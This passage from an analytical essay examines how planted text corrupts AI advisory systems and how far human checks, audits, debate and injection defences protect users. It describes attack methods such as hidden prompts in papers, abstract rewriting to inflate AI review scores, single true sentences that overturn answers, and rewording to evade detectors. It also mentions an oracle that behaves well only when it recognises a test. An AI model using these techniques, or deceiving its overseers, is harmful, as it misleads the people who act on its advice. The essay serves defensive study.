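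*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in summer 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of each group chose to look at the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

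The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Those with flawed advice also got their first-choice diagnosis right less often, by an adjusted 18.3 points. The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. The trial had no group without AI, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* helps to separate the two. It describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy to below the baseline.

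Training didn't make the physicians in Pakistan immune. It may still have helped, but every participant had received it, so the trial can't show by how much. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained physicians again saw six recommendations, three of them wrong. Half of them also saw a general figure for ChatGPT's accuracy, plus a traffic light and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, based on the judgements of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The other models could help because the errors were in ChatGPT's answers. If all four models had been given the same false guideline, the traffic light might well have been green for a wrong recommendation.

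The evidence on clinical experience is more mixed. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast-imaging cases with an AI's estimate of the cancer risk. Early-stage residents chose the correct next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. Advanced residents hardly changed, at 90.7% and 89.3%.

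An older study of 27 radiologists, described in *Augmentation or erosion*, found much less protection. Dratsch and colleagues showed the radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists were 82.3% accurate when the suggestions were correct and 45.5% accurate when they were wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

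Several differences could explain why experience protected people much better in one study than in the other. The residents read written findings, while the radiologists had to interpret the images themselves, so a wrong suggestion could also influence what they saw. The false risk estimates shown to the residents were off by at least 33 percentage points, and the advanced residents said they had little confidence in them. Unlike the radiologists, the residents had not first seen a run of correct estimates. An outsider who wants to mislead an expert would prefer the radiologists' situation, in which a system that has usually been right makes a modest error.

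### What inspecting the file can find

Software can look for hidden text without understanding the paper or résumé. Lin recommends extracting a document's text and comparing it with what character-recognition software reads from pictures of the pages. This should also catch the altered font, because the extracted words would not match the copyright line on the page. A reviewing system could avoid much of the problem by working from pictures of the pages, where white text doesn't show up. Security logs need a different check because the planted words are visible to anyone who opens the right entry.

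Finding hidden text doesn't always reveal who put it there. The organisers of NeurIPS 2026, a large machine-learning conference, hid text in submitted papers to catch reviewers who gave the papers to chatbots. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the reviewer Sören Auer found such text in a paper, blamed its authors and initially rejected it. He changed his mind after finding hidden text in a second paper.

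An author can also influence an AI reviewer without hiding anything. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed only a paper's abstract. A model wrote several new versions, an AI reviewer scored them, and the next round started from the highest-scoring one. One method kept the meaning the same, another wrote a new abstract from a summary of the paper, and a third exaggerated the paper's contribution. Each attempt took about five minutes and cost about a dollar.

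The main test used 80 papers that conferences had rejected. When the best of the three methods was counted for each paper, the new abstract significantly raised the AI's rating for about 38% of them. The average gain among these was 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. Some of these successes may be luck, because each paper had three chances to pass a test with a 5% false positive rate. But the success rate was higher, at more than half, among papers that the AI had clearly rejected at first. It was lower for 20 longer papers from the journal *Nature Communications*, at 20% with Gemini and 5% with GPT.

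A clearer abstract might deserve a slightly better mark for presentation, but the AI reviewers raised their marks for soundness and contribution more than that, even though the experiments were the same. Their repeated ratings of the same paper also tended to agree more closely after two of the three kinds of rewriting, so an editor who asked for several AI reviews could become more confident in the inflated score.

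Even the repeated scoring may be unnecessary. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that a single AI rewrite can raise a paper's scores, and calls this "paper laundering". Authors can do this openly without breaking any current conference policy, because they are allowed to use AI to improve their writing.

An editor who inspects such a file will find nothing wrong. It contains no hidden text and, unless the author has exaggerated, no false claims. Tests based on source authority don't help much either, because authors are entitled to describe their own work. Comparing the abstract with earlier drafts might show that the author tuned it, but the editor doesn't have those drafts and could hardly forbid revision. The editor can still read the paper and judge the experiments, but the AI was supposed to reduce that work. A recruiter has the same difficulty with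 a truthful résumé tuned to the employer's software, and a doctor with an accurate but one-sided summary of a drug's benefits.

### Why a duty to decide doesn't make a judgement independent

Professions usually deal with this risk by making a named person answerable for the decision. ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* makes reviewers responsible for everything in their reviews, whether or not they are allowed to use AI. ICLR similarly holds authors and reviewers responsible for what a model writes for them. Such rules give people a reason to be careful and establish whom organisers can punish. But a reviewer still has only the paper and the AI's account of it to go on. If the reviewer reads the account first and then looks in the paper for support, the planted text has already influenced where the reviewer looks.

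*Black Box Warning* quotes Linda Skitka and colleagues, who argued from experience in aviation that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to process all the information they have. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer more to answers that are harder to corroborate. Time pressure makes this worse for a security analyst with hundreds of alerts to clear.

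Deferring to the AI is also often the right decision. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made a diagnosis from an image, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. When they disagreed with the AI, they deferred to it 79.2% of the time, and 95.9% of those changes led to a correct diagnosis. When they kept their own diagnosis, they were right only 31.7% of the time. Professors deferred less often than residents, but still did so in 65.8% of disagreements. A clinician with this experience has good reason to trust the system on an ordinary case. That reason is much weaker if an outsider has chosen which case to corrupt, and the clinician usually can't tell that this has happened.

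ICML accidentally provided some of the best evidence that professionals can pass on planted words unchanged. For its 2026 conference, it assigned some reviewers to a group that could not use AI, and everyone in that group had either chosen this rule or said they would accept it. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers checked compliance by hiding an instruction in each paper. The instruction told a model to include in its review two phrases drawn at random from a list of 170,000. In tests before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

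The phrases turned up in 795 reviews by 506 people, about 1% of all reviews. A human checked every case, and the organisers rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of these reviewers. Anyone who rewrote the model's text or noticed the instruction could escape detection, and news of the method was public for almost the whole review period, so it caught only careless users. The phrases were harmless, so the results don't show how many reviewers would also have passed on an undeserved score. But all 506 had agreed to write their reviews without AI, and each submitted at least one containing phrases that someone else had planted.

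## How far checking an answer protects the person who acts on it

Holding a reviewer, a doctor or a board responsible for a decision does little good if they can't recognise bad advice. The case for trusting an advice-only system usually assumes that they can. It has four premises:

1. The system can cause harm only through an answer that somebody acts on.
2. Somebody checks every answer before acting on it.
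3. The check reveals any corruption in the answer.
4. Nobody acts on an answer that fails the check.

If all four are true, planted content may mislead the system, but it can't hurt anyone.

The premise about harm is true almost by definition for a system that only gives advice. But checking answers one at a time can miss some harm. In Oberman's model, harmless answers build up reliance, which increases the damage a later answer can do. People also have little reason to check an answer that requires no action, such as a security summary that reports no break-in.

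### Whether people check, and what they do next

People rarely open the pages cited in the AI summaries above Google's search results. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* describes the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on a cited source in 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) gives the same figures but notes that they are observational, so they don't prove that summaries stop people from clicking. Google shows summaries more often for questions, and many people who asked one may have wanted only a quick answer.

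People open few sources even when asked to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to evaluate answers from nine chatbots. ChatGPT's references had the highest click rate, about 12%, yet the students' average satisfaction was above 4 out of 5 for most of the chatbots. The sample was very small, but a larger experiment found similar behavior. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 308 Americans each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious assistant, which was wrong half the time. Four of the assistant's answers included links. 189 participants never opened a link, and only 45 opened at least one in each of those four answers.

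Opening a source seemed to help. When the assistant was wrong, participants who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but ignored them. Part of this difference may be because careful people open more links. But those who opened a source were still wrong 63% of the time, even though the sources were real and mostly accurate. They either missed the contradiction between the source and the assistant's answer, or noticed it and trusted the assistant anyway.

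A utility's staff have more at stake than people answering trivia, and checking is part of their job. They may still act on an answer that fails the check, because purchasing rules bind the board to the system's recommendation or because the deadline is the next day. Staff who reject an answer may also ask again. If the forum post corrupts every answer and the check catches one in five, there is a 96% chance that a corrupted answer gets through within two attempts. Even if the check catches 95%, a second attempt nearly doubles that chance, from 5% to about 10%.

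### Five kinds of question

Even a careful check can reveal nothing, because some answers are much harder to test than others. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) divides tasks into those that anyone can verify directly, those that can be verified once someone supplies the missing context, and those that nobody can verify with certainty because people disagree about the right answer. Whether a check catches planted content also depends on where the evidence comes from and when it arrives.

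| What staff can test the answer against | A question from the utility | What the test can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| The answer itself, which carries its own proof | Does this maintenance plan ever stop two pumps at once? | Whether the plan uses the right list of pumps |
| An independent measurement | Does C's controller keep chlorine within the legal limits? | Faults that take years to appear |
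| The sources the system read | How often have A's controllers failed elsewhere? | Whether those sources are true and complete |
| Events after the decision | Will C still supply spare parts in ten years? | Anything before the board votes |
| People's judgement | Which supplier is best for this utility? | How much each advantage should count |

Outsiders have the least room to manipulate people through answers that carry their own proof. A mathematical proof checker is a program that accepts an argument only if every step follows, and *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) points out that flattery has no effect on it. The same paper notes that nobody knows how to translate an empirical claim, such as that a drug target is promising, into a form such a program can check.

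Staff can check a maintenance plan by hand, though this is harder than it sounds. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, worked out when a person with limited time can rely on spot checks. In their scheme, the person picks requirements at random, checks each against fixed records and rejects the plan at the first failure. If a plan breaks at least one of $J$ requirements, one random check finds a violation with probability at least $1/J$, however the AI defends the plan. This guarantee also holds against an outsider who can't edit the records.

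Suppose a plan has 200 requirements and breaks one. Checking 20 of them at random finds the problem only 10% of the time, so staff would have to check nearly all of them to be fairly sure of finding it. But if staff misjudge one check in 100, a perfect plan passes all 200 checks only about 13% of the time. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc show that many small checks can still be better than one large one, because each is easier to do correctly. Their scheme requires someone to know both error rates, though, and it covers only claims that are definitely true or false.

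An independent measurement can be just as resistant to planting. If engineers connect C's controller to a test tank for a month, nothing posted on the forum can change the chlorine readings. But measurements cost money, and a month in a clean test tank is weak evidence of how the controller will perform in a hot summer with a failing sensor.

Checking an answer against the sources that the system read gives much weaker protection, because it shows only whether the system copied them correctly. If the forum thread contains the invented report about A, even a careful check against the thread will not reveal that the report is false.

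People who check an AI's citations will also find many faulty ones when no attacker is involved. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined 761,495 citations from ten models that had answered questions on 28 specialist forums. A language model graded each citation, and its grades agreed well with those of human annotators on a sample. By these grades, 30.6% of the citations distorted their source, and 27.1% came from a type of source unsuitable for the subject, such as a personal blog on a medical question. GPT-5 chose suitable sources but distorted them in 42.3% of its citations. A small Claude model distorted its sources in only 12.3% of its citations, but 30.1% came from unsuitable sources.

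The failures were also nearly independent of one another. Almost a fifth of all citations (19.8%) pointed to an unsuitable source but had no other fault, so someone who only compared sentences with sources would have accepted them. This helps an outsider who plants a post, because an accurate quotation from that post is the same kind of citation.

Some answers can't be tested before someone has to act on them. In ten years the utility will know whether C still sells spare parts, but the board has to vote now. Even then, the board may not know whether it chose the right supplier, because it will never see how A's controllers would have performed in the same plant. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes the check in such domains as an approximate judgement of quality, which improves the average result but doesn't guarantee a correct one.

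C's agent can choose which kind of question to corrupt. A signed offer would expose a false price, so he does better to distort the history of A's failures, which few people have recorded, or the weight the board gives to a cheap purchase. The final recommendation depends on all of these, so verifying it is at least as hard as verifying the hardest of them. If the staff confirm only the prices and the chlorine readings, the board may feel that they have checked the recommendation even though nobody has checked the parts the agent corrupted.

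### When every sentence is true

A reader can verify every claim in an answer and still not notice that the answer as a whole is slanted. Suppose the system recommends C to the board because A's controllers have had three faults at other plants, C's have run at four plants without an unplanned stop, and C's purchase price is $200,000 lower. Each claim links to a document that supports it.

The staff open every link and find no mistakes. But the answer leaves out the maintenance contracts, which cost $110,000 a year for C and $60,000 for A. With purchase prices of $1.8 million for C and $2 million for A, C costs $2.9 million over ten years, $300,000 more than A. The answer also leaves out a fifth plant, where C's controllers stopped twice, so C has its own record of faults.

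*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) explains that omissions are difficult to verify because the missing information leaves no text to inspect. Occasionally a reader can detect an omission from the facts that remain. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) discusses a German newspaper's report on a poll about the public broadcaster ARD, which said that only half of the respondents thought ARD's programmes were balanced and that 22% thought they leaned left. Since those figures don't add up to 100%, a reader can tell that something is missing. The newspaper had left out the 19% who considered ARD conservative. The utility has no such total to check against, because no one knows how many facts about a supplier there should be.

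AI reviewers also miss omissions far more often than additions. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), researchers altered lists of correct answers and asked language models to review them. The models caught 71–86% of the wrong entries when two had been added, but only 10–15% of the missing entries when two had been removed. The largest model did somewhat better on omissions, but only by proposing many entries that didn't belong. Each model worked alone and without extra information, so a reviewer with more help might do better.

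*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) relays an explanation for this difference. A reviewer can question only the items it can name, so it has to produce the complete list itself to confirm that nothing is missing.

Hospitals are better placed to check an AI summary for omissions because they hold the patient's full record. In *OmitEHR*, Lin and Welch (2026) trained software on summaries that clinicians wrote before language models became common, so it could learn which facts clinicians usually include. The software then flagged important facts from the record that an AI summary had left out. Two clinicians reviewed its flags for 25 hospital admissions and confirmed an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 for a more expensive method built on language models.

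This method would catch the omission if the system had read about C's maintenance contract and dropped it, but not if C's agent had left the contract out of the thread and the system had read nothing else. A simpler precaution would work in both cases. Before reading the answer, the staff can list what they need to know about every supplier, including maintenance costs and all known failures. If the answer omits the contract, C's entry for maintenance costs will be blank.

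True statements can also mislead by changing how a reader interprets the evidence. In *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) added one sentence to medical abstracts and code that 18 models had judged correctly. They designed the sentence to be true according to the source but to make one step of the reasoning look weaker than it was. In one case, an accurate remark that one operation was safe led a model to dismiss a separate security flaw with 98% stated confidence. With up to ten attempts per case, the attacks overturned an average of 54.9% of correct answers from commercial models and 80.0% from models that anyone can download.

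These rates are high partly because the attacker knew the right answer and could see how the model responded to each attempt. Without that feedback, a single sentence still overturned 26.8% of GPT-5.6 Terra's correct medical answers and 20.5% of its correct answers about code, even though the model had the original evidence throughout.

### Whether checking is easier than answering

Checking seems promising partly because judging an answer often takes less work than producing one. Solving a sudoku may take an hour, but anyone can check a finished grid in a minute. *Rubric Curriculum RL* explains that a person producing an answer has to search through many possibilities, while a checker looks at only one. Someone who can check answers can also produce one by testing candidates until one passes, so the two tasks differ in how much searching they take.

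Some experiments suggest that models are better at checking answers than at producing them. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), leading models solved hard mathematical problems and then graded each step of their own solutions. On most problems, they graded a larger share of the steps correctly than they had solved correctly. The evidence on factual claims is less clear. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that models were better at verifying facts than at producing them, but only after enough exposure to those facts in training. It also cites earlier work that found no such advantage on one set of factual questions.

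*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains how checking an answer can be harder than producing one. If a question has many correct answers, a producer needs to find only one of them, while a checker has to be able to judge any answer, including borderline cases. If all three suppliers could run the plant adequately, any engineer could name a suitable one in a second, but she might need weeks to check the claim that C is better than A.

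None of these comparisons includes someone trying to get a bad answer past the checker. C's agent only needs to find one wrong recommendation that looks right to the staff, and doesn't have to solve the utility's problem. To rule out an omission, the staff have to look for everything the answer should have contained, which is most of the research they had asked the system to do for them.

### What a passed check is worth

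A check can fail by passing a corrupted answer or by rejecting a good one. Let $c$ be the share of answers that planted content has corrupted, $d$ the share of corrupted answers that the check catches, and $f$ the share of good answers that it wrongly rejects. Among the answers that pass, the corrupted share is

$$\frac{c(1-d)}{c(1-d)+(1-c)(1-f)}$$

Suppose that 10% of answers are corrupted and that the check wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 900 are good, and 855 of those pass. The rest depends on how many of the 100 corrupted answers the check catches:

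| Corrupted answers caught | Corrupted answers that pass | Corrupted share of passed answers | Corrupted share of rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 68% |
| 20% | 80 | 8.6% | 31% |
| 5% | 95 | 10% | 10% |

The 95% check reduces the risk from one answer in ten to about one in 170, while the 20% check hardly changes it. With the 5% check, good and bad answers fail equally often, so it protects the staff no better than rejecting every twentieth answer without reading it.

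A useless check may also make people more confident. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, when the assistant was wrong and gave no explanation, including links in its answer raised participants' confidence in their own answers from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, although most participants opened no links. A board told that staff have "verified" a recommendation may similarly stop looking for problems, even if the check was very unlikely to find any.

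Passing a check multiplies the odds that an answer is corrupted by $(1-d)/(1-f)$, which is about 0.84 for the 20% check. A second check of the same quality would reduce the corrupted share from 8.6% to about 7.3%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. A second staff member who opens the same thread and misses the same omission as the first adds no protection.

The detection rate also depends on the attack. The same person may catch 95% of false prices but only 5% of omitted contracts, so an outsider will prefer to omit a contract. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that real checks can be about as weak as that 5% rate. They asked a language model to find the added sentence in medical cases where the attack had succeeded. It found the sentence 7.5% of the time, but reported a suspicious sentence in 25.6% of unaltered cases. Finding the exact sentence is harder than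 noticing that something is wrong, so 7.5% may understate how often such a check would raise an alarm. Still, people will soon ignore a checker that raises so many false alarms.

### Random audits

Staff who can't check every answer thoroughly can check a sample. Armstrong proposed this for oracles in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*. The operators would ask only questions that people could solve themselves, given enough time, and would exhaustively test perhaps a thousand of the answers. They would pick these at random, and only after the oracle had answered, because a deceptive machine might behave better if it could recognise a test. Armstrong thought this would give a fairly good estimate of how trustworthy the oracle was, however many questions people asked it.

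The chance that $n$ random audits find at least one corrupted answer is

$$1-(1-pd)^n$$

where $p$ is the share of corrupted answers and $d$ is again the share that an audit catches. If one answer in 1,000 is corrupted, 100 perfect audits find one with probability 9.5%. If each audit catches only 20% of corruption, the probability drops to 2%. With Armstrong's thousand audits, the figures are 63% and 18%. To have a 95% chance of finding a corrupted answer, the utility would need about 3,000 perfect audits or 15,000 weak ones.

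Audits are better at setting an upper limit on the share of corrupted answers. If 1,000 perfect audits find no corruption, the utility can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of answers are corrupted. If the audits catch only 20% of corrupted answers, the limit is still only about 1.5%.

But the average matters little to C's agent, who wants to corrupt one answer. The utility may ask a thousand questions about pipes and pumps and only one about its next control system. If the answer to that one is corrupted, the corruption rate is only about one in 1,000, but the utility buys the wrong controllers. A random audit would almost certainly pick a question about pipes or pumps instead. The utility should therefore check the answers behind expensive decisions every time and use random audits for the rest.

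Armstrong also expected the risk of getting caught in an audit to give an oracle a reason to behave. That reason doesn't apply to an honest system, which has nothing to hide, and an anonymous forum user has little to fear from an audit. Audits can still help against outsiders, because staff who trace one corrupted answer to the forum thread can recheck every other answer that used the thread, if they have kept records of what the system read. The supplier question fails Armstrong's condition because people can't settle it with certainty, however long they work on it. He thought such checks were probably too uncertain to rely on.

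### Judging the adviser instead of the answer

People who can't test a claim often ask whether they should trust the person making it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, studied a novice who must choose between two disagreeing experts. He called statements esoteric if the novice can't tell whether they are true, and exoteric if the novice can. A statement may change from one to the other over time. In 2000, only astronomers could say whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens.

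Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to judge between experts: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other appraisals, signs of bias, and past record. A novice who can't follow the arguments may still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman considered this a real but inconclusive sign of expertise, and he warned that speed and polish can come from practice in debating. Speed and polish are even weaker evidence with a language model, which writes fluently regardless of what it has read. With only one adviser, there is also no opponent to raise objections.

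Agreement is the evidence that an outsider can fake most cheaply. Let $H$ be the claim that A's controllers failed, and let $X$ and $Y$ be the events that two sources assert it. Goldman measured the strength of their joint testimony by a ratio that splits into two parts:

$$\frac{P(X,Y\mid H)}{P(X,Y\mid \neg H)}=\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \neg H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X,H)}{P(Y\mid X,\neg H)}$$

If the second source repeats the first whether or not the claim is true, the last fraction equals 1 and the second source adds no evidence. Goldman's examples are a guru's followers and people who spread a rumour. The same holds if the second source copies only some claims, as long as it is equally likely to copy true and false ones. So if two blogs repeat the forum post and the system cites all three, the board has one piece of evidence. It has a second only if a blogger would have noticed if the story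 were false, for example by telephoning the plant before writing about it.

Checking the adviser's credentials and looking for bias don't help the board much either. Good test results for the model don't show that the thread it read was reliable. Goldman cites a study of research on cancer drugs in which 38% of reports with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those that drug companies had paid for. A board that looks for this kind of bias will ask whether its adviser has anything to gain. The honest system has nothing to gain, so it passes, even though the person who shaped its answer wants C to win.

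Goldman thought that an expert's past record might be the best evidence available to a novice. The utility's system may have two excellent years behind it, but that record comes mostly from questions that nobody was trying to corrupt, so the board can't use it to judge how the system performs when somebody tries. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more sceptical than Goldman about the whole approach, questioning whether novices can reliably use it to reach better justified judgements.

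Economists study a similar problem with credence goods, which are services whose quality customers can't judge even after paying for them. A car owner, for example, may be unable to tell whether a repair was necessary. A mechanic who both finds the fault and sells the repair has a reason to exaggerate the fault. Customers can protect themselves by paying for a diagnosis from someone who doesn't do repairs, and the law can make sellers liable for bad work.

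An honest advisory system looks like the independent diagnosis because it sells no control systems. Planted content undermines this protection by letting the seller write part of the diagnosis. Liability helps little if nobody can find out who wrote the post. The utility could also pay for a second opinion, but an engineer who relies on the same thread would fail Goldman's test of independence.

### Explanations, AI critics and debate

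People who doubt an answer often ask the system to explain it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, explanations made participants more likely to agree with the assistant whether it was right or wrong. When answers had no links, explanations raised agreement with correct answers from 67.2% to 78.2% and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. This fits the earlier finding that deceptive explanations can persuade people more than honest ones.

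Links worked better, reducing agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% when they came without an explanation. With an explanation, agreement was 76.9%. Participants agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. However, the links in this experiment led to honest pages, and a slanted thread need not contradict itself. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reviews other studies with mixed results and suggests that explaining where an answer is uncertain may help more than defending it.

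The staff could also ask another AI to criticise the answer. *Beyond Self-Critique* (2026) warns that critics running on the same underlying model can repeat a claim to one another without adding evidence. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) notes that models with shared training data make related mistakes, so the majority can be confidently wrong. In one of the two studies in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people checked GPT-4's answers themselves through online research, and some also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to evaluate its claims. The paper concludes that it is difficult to give meaningful help to people who know that a system is usually, but not always, right.

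Using different models doesn't solve the problem if all of them read the same corrupted material. Hu and colleagues had three models from different developers debate cases where the attack had already misled one of them, and all three saw the added sentence. The researchers chose the cases so that half of the teams began with the right answer. After the debate, 23.7% of the teams that began with the right answer had switched to a wrong one, while only 4.7% of those that began with a wrong answer had switched to the right one. The overall error rate rose from 50% to 59.5%. Hu and colleagues suggest that agreement among the models reinforced the same misreading, since the debate added no new evidence.

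Debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them, has better results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects. Judges chose the correct statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% of the time after. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. Most users of an advisory system, including the utility, are in this second situation. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that people judged disputed facts more accurately after a debate than after consulting one adviser.

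The staff can't safely hand the judging to a weaker AI. In one of Carro and colleagues' comparisons, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that drop was not statistically significant. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work in which debate did better than three other oversight methods, but all four worked less well as the supervised system became stronger.

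Carro and colleagues gave their debaters no planted documents, so their results don't show how well debate would work against C's agent. Debate could help the board if the model arguing for A searched for its own evidence and found C's maintenance contract. If both debaters read only the forum thread, the contract wouldn't come up in the debate.

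## Defences that act before the answer reaches the operator

Planted text may already have changed an answer by the time the utility's staff check it. Software can intervene earlier, while the system is still fetching and reading its material. Most of these defences come from work on AI agents, which send emails or issue refunds on their own, so engineers designed many of them to stop harmful actions. The utility's system only gives advice, so a defence helps only if it changes what the system writes.

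### Marking and screening outside text

The simplest defences show the model which parts of its input came from outside. Spotlighting puts markers around each fetched passage so that the model can treat the text between them as material to read and not as instructions. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after each passage. Both depend on the model not following instructions in the passages. Screening instead uses a detector to delete whatever looks planted before the passage reaches the model that writes the answer.

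Models already resist most planted instructions without these defences. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model.

Marking helps some models more than others. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) reports tests with planted text disguised to suit its subject. Spotlighting cut the attacks' success rate from 14.4% to 6.7% with Claude Haiku 4.5, but with a small Llama model it rose from 22.2% to 23.3%. Paraphrasing, which rewrites the text before the model acts on it, lowered the rate with all three models tested, to between 3.3% and 10%. But a faithful paraphrase of the invented report about A's controllers would still include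 the claim that they failed, so paraphrasing probably protects better against disguised orders than against false facts.

An adviser should also tell its operator when it finds something suspicious, but training a model to ignore planted orders can make it worse at this. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave two versions of a Llama model 4,300 emails containing planted orders and asked for summaries that flagged anything suspicious. Neither version obeyed the orders. The ordinary version flagged 89.8% of them, while SecAlign, a version trained to resist them, flagged only 54.6%. A utility that used SecAlign would less often learn that somebody had tried to influence its adviser.

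### Tracking where each value came from

Provenance tracking checks where information came from rather than how it is worded. The software labels each value with its source as it arrives, and the label stays with the value when the system copies it or passes it to another step. Before the system takes any action with consequences, the software checks the labels and blocks the action if an important value came from a source that isn't allowed to supply it.

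CaMeL, a system by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, labels data by its source so that rules can restrict which sources the agent uses. In a refund dispute, for example, a rule could require the amount to come from the shop's order record. If the agent takes a larger amount from the buyer's message, the label shows where it came from, however persuasive the message was.

The check runs just before the agent acts, so it does little to protect a summary. Planted text can change what a summary says without changing any payment or recipient, and then the software has no forbidden value to block. A stricter rule could block any answer that draws on the forum, but that would amount to banning the forum. Zhang and colleagues also point out that systems of this kind don't by themselves establish that the material they let through is true, or that its source is entitled to settle the question.

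The labels could still help the utility if the system printed them. A board that sees "one anonymous forum post" beside the claim about A's controllers knows what to check. But the model would have to keep claims from different sources separate while it writes, and the research tools described earlier often blended them.

### Seven defences and a disputed refund

Zhang and colleagues, who define injection by what a source has authority to decide, compared seven defences on 90 cases from office work, software development and marketplace disputes. In each case, an AI agent doing an ordinary task must read something written by an interested party, such as a supplier or a buyer. The user has also named a record or procedure that settles the decision.

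Five models played the agent: DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each worked through the 90 cases without an attack and then faced 1,433 attacks, once with no defence and once with each of the seven defences. An attack succeeded if the agent caused the specific harm the researchers had defined beforehand.

Most of the attacks targeted a single belief. In the refund dispute described earlier, the buyer wants $1,074.99 instead of the authorised $899.99 and can try to get it by changing any of six beliefs. Each percentage below is an average over all the cases that used that type of attack, not just the refund dispute.

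| Belief under attack | What the buyer wants the agent to believe | Success with no defence | Success after screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| The objective | The task is to pay $1,074.99 | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The rule for deciding | Policy adds a $175 repair cost | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| The consequences | A smaller refund will lead the buyer's bank to reverse the payment | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| The available options | The software rejects smaller amounts | 19.0% | 3.9% |
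| The meaning of a figure | The $899.99 on the screen leaves out a repair allowance | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| The facts | The record authorises $1,074.99 | 18.6% | 12.1% |

The last column shows the screening part of a defence called DRIFT, which uses a language model to find and remove text that conflicts with the user's request. It stopped most attacks on the objective but far fewer false statements of fact. With the two models the researchers examined closely, it completely removed 78% to 85% of the attacks on the objective, but only 26% to 34% of those that misstated a fact or the meaning of a figure. Unlike a demand for money, which looks out of place in a buyer's evidence, a false statement about the total looks like the evidence the agent was supposed to read.

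Attackers can also reword their text to avoid detection. The researchers rewrote the attacks for up to three rounds against a separate detector that saw the planted item but not the user's request. Its detection rate fell from 98.9% to 74.3% for attacks on the objective and from 66.3% to 31.9% for false facts. But the rewritten false facts were no better than the originals at getting past DRIFT's own screen.

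The seven defences differed greatly in how much ordinary work they allowed:

| Defence | What it does | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | 15.6% | 98.7% |
| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 10.4% | 98.5% |
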